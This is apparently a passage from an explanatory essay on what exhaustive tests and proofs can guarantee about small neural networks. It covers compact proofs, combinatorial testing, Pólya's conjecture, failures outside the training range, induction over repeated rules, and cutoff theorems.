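The averaging step in the table doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. To see why it helps, suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number in the list. For one last number, the first part is 0 and the second is 10 or 11. For another, the first part is 10 and the second is 0 or 1. The score is never below 10, but a proof that minimizes each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 + 0 = 0, because it combines values that belong to different last numbers.

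The fix is to move the average of the second part into the first. The averages in the two cases are 10.5 and 0.5, so the first part becomes 10.5 in both. The rest of the second part is never below −0.5, so the proof now gives the correct minimum of 10. This helps because the researchers knew which parts of the network depended strongly on which numbers.

Where they lacked such knowledge, the proof had to assume the worst case. The network's attention scores form a 64 by 64 table, and nearly all of it follows one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, in which the score rises with the number. A proof can replace the table with this pattern, but it must then allow for everything the pattern leaves out.

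The leftovers are small, but the table is the product of several matrices, each with its own leftovers. In the real network, these mostly don't reinforce one another. In a simpler case, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but someone who doesn't know the signs has to allow for 100. Multiplying matrices makes the problem worse. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error in the table was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

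They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but the result would no longer be a proof.

The results also suggest that a better explanation of a network gives a better guarantee. Among proofs that used only the main attention pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that followed the pattern more closely. A loose guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation is missing something.

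#### Longer lists and larger networks

The same arguments work for longer lists. When the task is to find the largest of twenty numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far beyond any computer. The method that guaranteed 95.31% for four numbers takes less than two minutes to guarantee an average of 88.4% for twenty.

This is impressive coverage, but the proof still allows about 10³⁵ wrong answers. A small sample could give a tighter bound on the error rate for random lists. These networks are about 99.5% accurate, and five failures in 1,000 random tests would support an accuracy of at least 98.9% with 95% confidence. The proof's guarantee doesn't depend on a confidence level, however, and because the proof handles the inputs in separate groups, it can also give a guarantee for other distributions, which a sample drawn from one distribution can't.

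The proof also does not strictly apply to the running network, because it assumes exact real numbers, while the network and the calculation both use rounded ones. Gross and colleagues believe that existing methods could bound the difference, but they left this for later.

Their transformers also lacked the layers known as MLPs, which hold a large share of the weights in most language models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies MLPs in networks trained on modular addition. Checking an MLP by running it on every input takes time proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of weights. The paper aims to reduce that to roughly the number of inputs plus the number of weights. To do this, it treats the MLP as approximating an integral, the area under a curve, with rectangles. The weights determine the widths and heights of the rectangles, so a proof can try to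 bound the error from the weights alone.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that compact proofs now give useful guarantees for modular addition and more general group operations, and that more detailed explanations again led to better guarantees. These networks are still small, and the main obstacle to larger ones is that people have had to write each proof by hand. The paper proposes starting from a sparse crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first using features shared across the first network's layers. This might automate part of the explanation, but any behaviour that the features don't capture would still weaken the guarantee.

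### Combinatorial testing

In combinatorial testing, the tester chooses a number *t* and runs a set of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of *t* settings. The method doesn't require access to a system's weights or code.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example with ten on/off settings, which can be set in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. With *t* = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three settings and eight ways to set each group, which makes 960 combinations. Each test covers 120 of these, one for each group, and 13 well-chosen tests can cover all 960.

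If the system passes all 13 tests, every combination of three settings has occurred in at least one successful test. To conclude that the system works for all 1,024 inputs, the tester must also assume that every failure comes from some combination of at most three settings that always causes a failure, whatever the other settings are. Under this assumption, any fault would have made at least one of the 13 tests fail, so passing them all proves the system correct.

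The premise has some support for ordinary software. NIST researchers studied failures in real programs and found that most involved only one or two factors. Failures that needed more factors were progressively rarer, and none they found needed more than six. But this evidence is about typical programs, so a tester can't use it to rule out a more complicated fault in a particular one.

Suppose a fault appears only when four settings have particular values. There are 3,360 possible combinations of four settings and their values, and each test includes 210 of them. Thirteen tests can include at most 2,730, so they miss at least 630. A fault triggered by one of those 630 would cause failures on 64 of the 1,024 inputs, but the system would still pass all thirteen tests.

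Even so, the 13 tests are a better choice than 13 random ones if most faults are simple. The chosen tests always find a fault that depends on three settings, while 13 random tests would find it only about 82% of the time, because it affects an eighth of the inputs.

The premise fails for the histogram network that was wrong on 42 lists. The network was wrong only when some value occurred six or seven times in a list of seven, so if the factors are the list's positions, each failure depends on at least six of them. A set of tests could include every combination of values for every set of five positions and still contain none of the failing lists.

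## What a verified domain says about inputs outside it

A complete test of every list of up to seven values doesn't cover any list of eight. For any system that is correct up to size *N*, another system could give the same answers up to *N* and a wrong one at *N* + 1, and no test that stops at *N* can distinguish them. To claim anything about larger inputs, a tester needs a further premise about how the system works. A long run of successes is not enough, since one pattern in number theory held for more than 900 million cases before it failed.

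### Pólya's conjecture

The Liouville function *λ*(*n*) is 1 if the whole number *n* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so *λ*(12) = −1. Let *L*(*x*) be the sum of *λ*(1) to *λ*(*x*), which starts 1, 0, −1, 0, −1. According to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (Humphries, 2011), calculations up to *x* = 1,500 helped lead George Pólya to conjecture in 1919 that *L*(*x*) is never positive from *x* = 2 onwards.

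*A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function* (Tanaka, 1980) calculates *L*(*x*) for every *x* up to a billion. *L*(*x*) is negative from *x* = 587 to 906,150,255, then reaches 0, and at 906,150,257 is positive for the first time since *x* = 1. It is positive for about 305,000 of the next 338,000 values, then negative up to a billion. *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* reports that a later scan to 250 billion found no further counterexamples, but that others have since found one near 352 trillion.

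A complete check of the first 900 million values would therefore have found only successes after *x* = 1. A random sample of 10,000 values from the first billion would have had about a 95% chance of including a counterexample. This comparison ignores the work of computing each value, which is substantial because *L*(*x*) is a running total and calculating even one value normally requires the terms before it. If a system will receive inputs from a larger domain, a modest sample of that domain can reveal more than a complete test of a smaller one.

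Albert Ingham gave a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture before anyone had found a counterexample. He showed that it would imply an unlikely relation between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of primes. Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958.

Humphries also describes two similar sums studied by Mossinghoff and Trudgian. One divides each *λ*(*n*) by the fourth root of *n*, and the other by its square root. Both sums stay at or below zero from *x* = 17 to a trillion. Mossinghoff and Trudgian nevertheless conjecture that the fourth-root sum changes sign infinitely often and that the square-root sum never becomes positive again. The conjectures differ because of theory rather than the computed signs, since Ingham's argument applies only to the fourth-root sum.

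### Networks trained on part of a range

Neural networks can fail on inputs just outside the range of their training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks on parts of several tasks, using the same designs as networks written by a language model. The table shows the lowest and highest scores outside the training range across three training seeds.

| Task | Training range | Score within the range | Score outside it |
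| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day of week | Years 1900 to 2099 | About 100% | 7% to 15% of dates in 1600–1899 and 2100–2399 |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 999 | About 100% | 0% of numerals from 1,000 to 3,999 |
| Distance through a maze | Up to 10 × 10 cells | 98.6% to 99.7% of cells | 0.005% to 0.15% of cells in 30 × 30 mazes |

Guessing the weekday at random would give 14%, so the calendar networks had learned nothing useful about other centuries. They have a separate on/off input for each digit in each position of the year, and the inputs for digits that occur only in other centuries are always off during training. Training adjusts a weight only when its input is on, so the data never adjusts the weights on those inputs. Adding every remaining date from 1900 to 2099 wouldn't help, because the same inputs would still be off.

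Encoding the century as a single number removed the unused switches, but the networks then gave correct answers for at most 2.9% of the dates outside the domain. Data from two centuries is compatible with many different rules for the other centuries.

### A network with a known limit

The shortest-path network that the language model wrote also fails on large inputs, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues can say exactly where. Its input is a graph, a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges that each have a whole-number length from 1 to 5. The network returns the distance from a chosen source to every node.

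The network stores each distance as a "closeness", equal to 4,096 minus the distance. The source starts at 4,096 and every other node at 0. In each round, the network calculates the closeness a node would have if reached through each neighbour by subtracting the length of the connecting edge from the neighbour's closeness. The node keeps the largest of these values and its current closeness.

Suppose an edge of length 1 joins the source to node A, another of length 1 joins A to node B, and an edge of length 5 joins the source directly to B. After one round, A has closeness 4,095 and B has 4,091, which correspond to distances of 1 and 5. In the next round, the route through A raises B's closeness to 4,094, which gives the correct distance of 2.

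Closeness never falls below 0, so the network returns 4,096 for every node more than 4,096 away. On a chain of edges of length 5, the node at hop 819 is at distance 4,095, and the network returns the correct answer. The node at hop 820 is at distance 4,100, but the network returns 4,096. If every edge has length 1, the first error comes at hop 4,097. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded both predictions before running the network, and both were correct.

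The network passed all earlier tests, which used graphs of up to 200 nodes. Those tests couldn't have revealed the limit, because a shortest path through 200 nodes has at most 199 edges and a length of at most 995. The smallest graph on which the network can fail has 821 nodes, so even testing every smaller graph would have found no errors.

### Checking one step instead of every input

A finite check can cover inputs of every size when the system applies the same small rule over and over. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to fill such a block of nine cells. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked a network for one step of the game on all 512, which proves it correct on boards of any size. (The boards wrap around at the edges and need at least three cells on each side.)

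The shortest-path network repeats its rule for many rounds, so its proof also needs induction. Let *c* be a node's present closeness and *m* the best value it can get through a neighbour. The network computes

relu(*c*) + relu(*m* − *c*),

where relu replaces a negative number with 0. This should equal the larger of *c* and *m*. In the declared domain, *c* is between 0 and 4,096 and *m* is between −5 and 4,096, which gives 4,097 × 4,102 pairs, or about 16.8 million. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked every pair.

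The induction shows that after *t* rounds, each node's closeness is 4,096 minus the length of the shortest route with at most *t* edges, or 0 if that is negative or there is no such route:

1. Before the first round, only the source has a route with no edges. It has closeness 4,096 and the other nodes have 0, as the claim requires.
2. Suppose the claim holds after *t* rounds. All values of *c* and *m* are then within the checked ranges, so the next update correctly keeps the larger one. The best route with at most *t* + 1 edges either has at most *t* edges or arrives through a neighbour that is at most *t* edges from the source. The update compares these possibilities and keeps the shorter route, so the claim also holds after *t* + 1 rounds.
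3. A shortest path never needs to visit a node twice, so in a graph of *n* nodes it has at most *n* − 1 edges. After *n* − 1 rounds, the network has the true distance to every node within 4,096.

The check of 16.8 million pairs covers infinitely many graphs because the network uses the same rule at every node in every round, and the values it feeds back into the rule stay within the checked range. Bhattacharjee and colleagues established from the weights that the network has this form. The result also gives the network's exact answer for nodes that are too far away, which let them predict the failures.

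The network can still give the right answer for an input outside the declared domain. The domain excludes edges of length 6, but the formula gives the larger of *c* and *m* whenever *c* isn't negative, so the network would handle those edges too. The 16.8 million checks stop at *m* = −5, so this conclusion comes from algebra.

Numerical precision can limit a proof of this kind. For the maze network, 80 combinations of a cell and its surroundings cover grids of every size. But the network keeps running totals, and a sum that must stay within float32's exact range can grow by 12 at each step, so the proof holds for at most 1,398,101 steps.

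### The gene finder

The gene-finding network has no such limit, because its internal numbers don't grow with the length of the input. It reads DNA three letters at a time. There are 4³ = 64 possible triplets, called codons. For each codon, the network should output the corresponding amino acid if it is inside a gene, and "not in a gene" otherwise.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found every internal state the network can reach by applying all 64 codons to its initial state, then to each new state, until no more appeared. There were only three states, so 3 × 64 = 192 transitions describe everything the network can do. They checked all 192, along with the output for each state and codon. Longer DNA strings only repeat these transitions, so the network is correct on strings of every length, provided that reading starts at the right letter.

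### A learned example

A language model wrote the gene finder and the shortest-path network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) applies similar reasoning to rules that networks learned by training. The networks control an agent on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the agent reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. The networks learn from recordings of an expert program's actions, but not of its internal states.

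The training recordings for decimal addition used numbers of at most three digits. Several of the resulting networks passed tests on numbers of 5,000 digits, and adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines took 50,070,010 correct steps. These tests still only sampled the possible inputs, using ten random pairs at each tested length and pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit.

To get a proof, Papazov and colleagues extracted a finite table from each of several trained networks, giving the next state and action for every state and symbol. A program checks the entries, and an induction argument shows that the table matches the expert for as long as the calculation runs. They report eight such proofs, which cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication and a controller that can simulate any binary Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. The language model GPT-6 Astra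 wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified the arguments.

The proofs apply unconditionally only to the extracted tables. A trained network follows its table if small deviations in its internal numbers never become large enough to change an action. Papazov and colleagues support this assumption with measurements but don't prove it, so the guarantee for the running network is weaker than the gene finder's.

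They also built incorrect controllers that match every action of the expert on all inputs up to the training length but stop too early on longer ones. These need 14 states for binary addition and 38 for binary multiplication, compared with 11 and 32 for the correct programs. So even testing every input up to the training length can't distinguish a correct controller from a slightly larger incorrect one.

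Training seems to avoid these incorrect controllers. In each group of six runs with networks large enough to contain such controllers, five runs reached the longest test length. Papazov and colleagues see this as evidence that training favours rules that generalise, but they do not establish why or how reliably it does so.

### Small scopes and cutoffs

Software designers often rely on small cases without a proof. Alloy, a language created by Daniel Jackson, lets them describe a design and search for situations that break its intended properties. A "scope" limits the number of objects of each kind in the search. Jackson's small-scope hypothesis is that most faults show up in a small scope.

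The scopes have to be small because the number of cases grows quickly. If any object can link to any object, including itself, there are 2⁹ = 512 arrangements of three objects, about 34 million of five, and about 10³⁰ of ten. The Alloy forum thread *Larger scope to make sure?* includes the rule of thumb that if three to five objects of each kind give no counterexample, a larger counterexample is "highly unlikely (but not impossible)". Course slides from the University of Washington describe the hypothesis as unproven.

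The hypothesis is plausible for faults that involve a relation between a few objects, because a failing example needs only those objects. A frequency-ranking network that Lee and colleagues trained fits this pattern, since its shortest reported failure was a list of two values. Their histogram network is an exception, since it was correct on all 9,330 lists of up to five values and began to fail at six. The shortest-path network is a more extreme exception, since it first fails at 821 nodes. A fault that depends on a fixed capacity, such as the largest number a program can store, stays hidden until an input exceeds that capacity, which can be far beyond any small scope.

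A cutoff theorem replaces the hypothesis with a proof that checking up to a particular size is enough. If a search up to that size finds no counterexample, none exists at any size. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* proposes such thresholds for some Alloy formulas.

The gene finder has a cutoff of six codons. If the network is correct on every DNA string up to that length, about 70 billion in all, it is correct at every length. The network has three states, and the rule it implements only has to track whether the current position is inside a gene, so together they have at most 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. In the shortest string on which the network is wrong, no combination can occur before two different codons, because removing the codons between the two occurrences would leave a shorter string with the same error. That string therefore has at most six codons. Checking the 192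 transitions takes far less computation, but both methods depend on knowing from the weights that there are only three states.

Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find a cutoff for every pair of agents that write on an unlimited grid. A cutoff is an input length such that if two agents agree on every input up to that length, they agree on all inputs. An algorithm that found one for any pair would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable. Proofs are still possible for particular agents, and exist for the eight extracted tables, but someone has to find an argument that fits each one.

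### Are these only toy tasks?

Tasks involving calendars, checksums and short lists are simple, and critics can fairly ask whether complete tests are possible only where they matter least. The tester also usually has an ordinary program that already does the task and serves as the reference.

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, asked language models to write players for new games, either as the weights of a fixed network or as Python programs. The best model's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts at unseen levels, while Python programs by the four strongest models succeeded in 97% to 100%. Lehmann concludes that writing a program is the better approach where a program can solve the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also accept that a program is simpler for a rule that stands alone. They see a use for certified networks on hardware designed to run a fixed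 network, in models that combine learned and exact parts, and as test cases with known answers.

The objection therefore holds for most of these networks as products, but small domains also occur in important software. The single-precision mathematical functions that Gladman and colleagues ran on every input are components of many larger programs. A fault in a component like this can be expensive, as the Pentium division flaw showed.

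Dijkstra's estimate for a program of a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, shows how much verified components can help. Proving 900 of them correct raises the program's chance of being correct from about 37% to about 90%, even though many of those 900 could be individually trivial.

This calculation assumes that each component receives only inputs from its declared domain, which the surrounding system may not ensure. In the three-node example, a caller who stopped the shortest-path network after one round instead of two would get a distance of 5 for B instead of 2. The network's guard flags only an output of 4,096, so it wouldn't catch this error. The caller has to count the nodes and run enough rounds.

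The surrounding system also determines the arithmetic. Lehmann found that switching to the less precise TF32 mode changed the decisions of 11 of 60 networks written by language models.

An input can also be inside the domain and still be wrong. If a scanner misreads 1 March as 7 March, the calendar network returns the correct weekday for 7 March. Checking that the date exists doesn't catch the error, because both dates exist. A proof about the calendar network can't reduce scanner errors.

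When a component's inputs come from another small component, a designer can run the earlier one on its whole domain and confirm that every output is a valid input to the next. Otherwise the system needs a guard and a fallback for inputs the guard rejects. With the shortest-path network, the system could send any node with an output of 4,096 to an ordinary shortest-path program. The program would also recompute nodes whose true distance is exactly 4,096, which the network already gets right, but this would only add some unnecessary computation.
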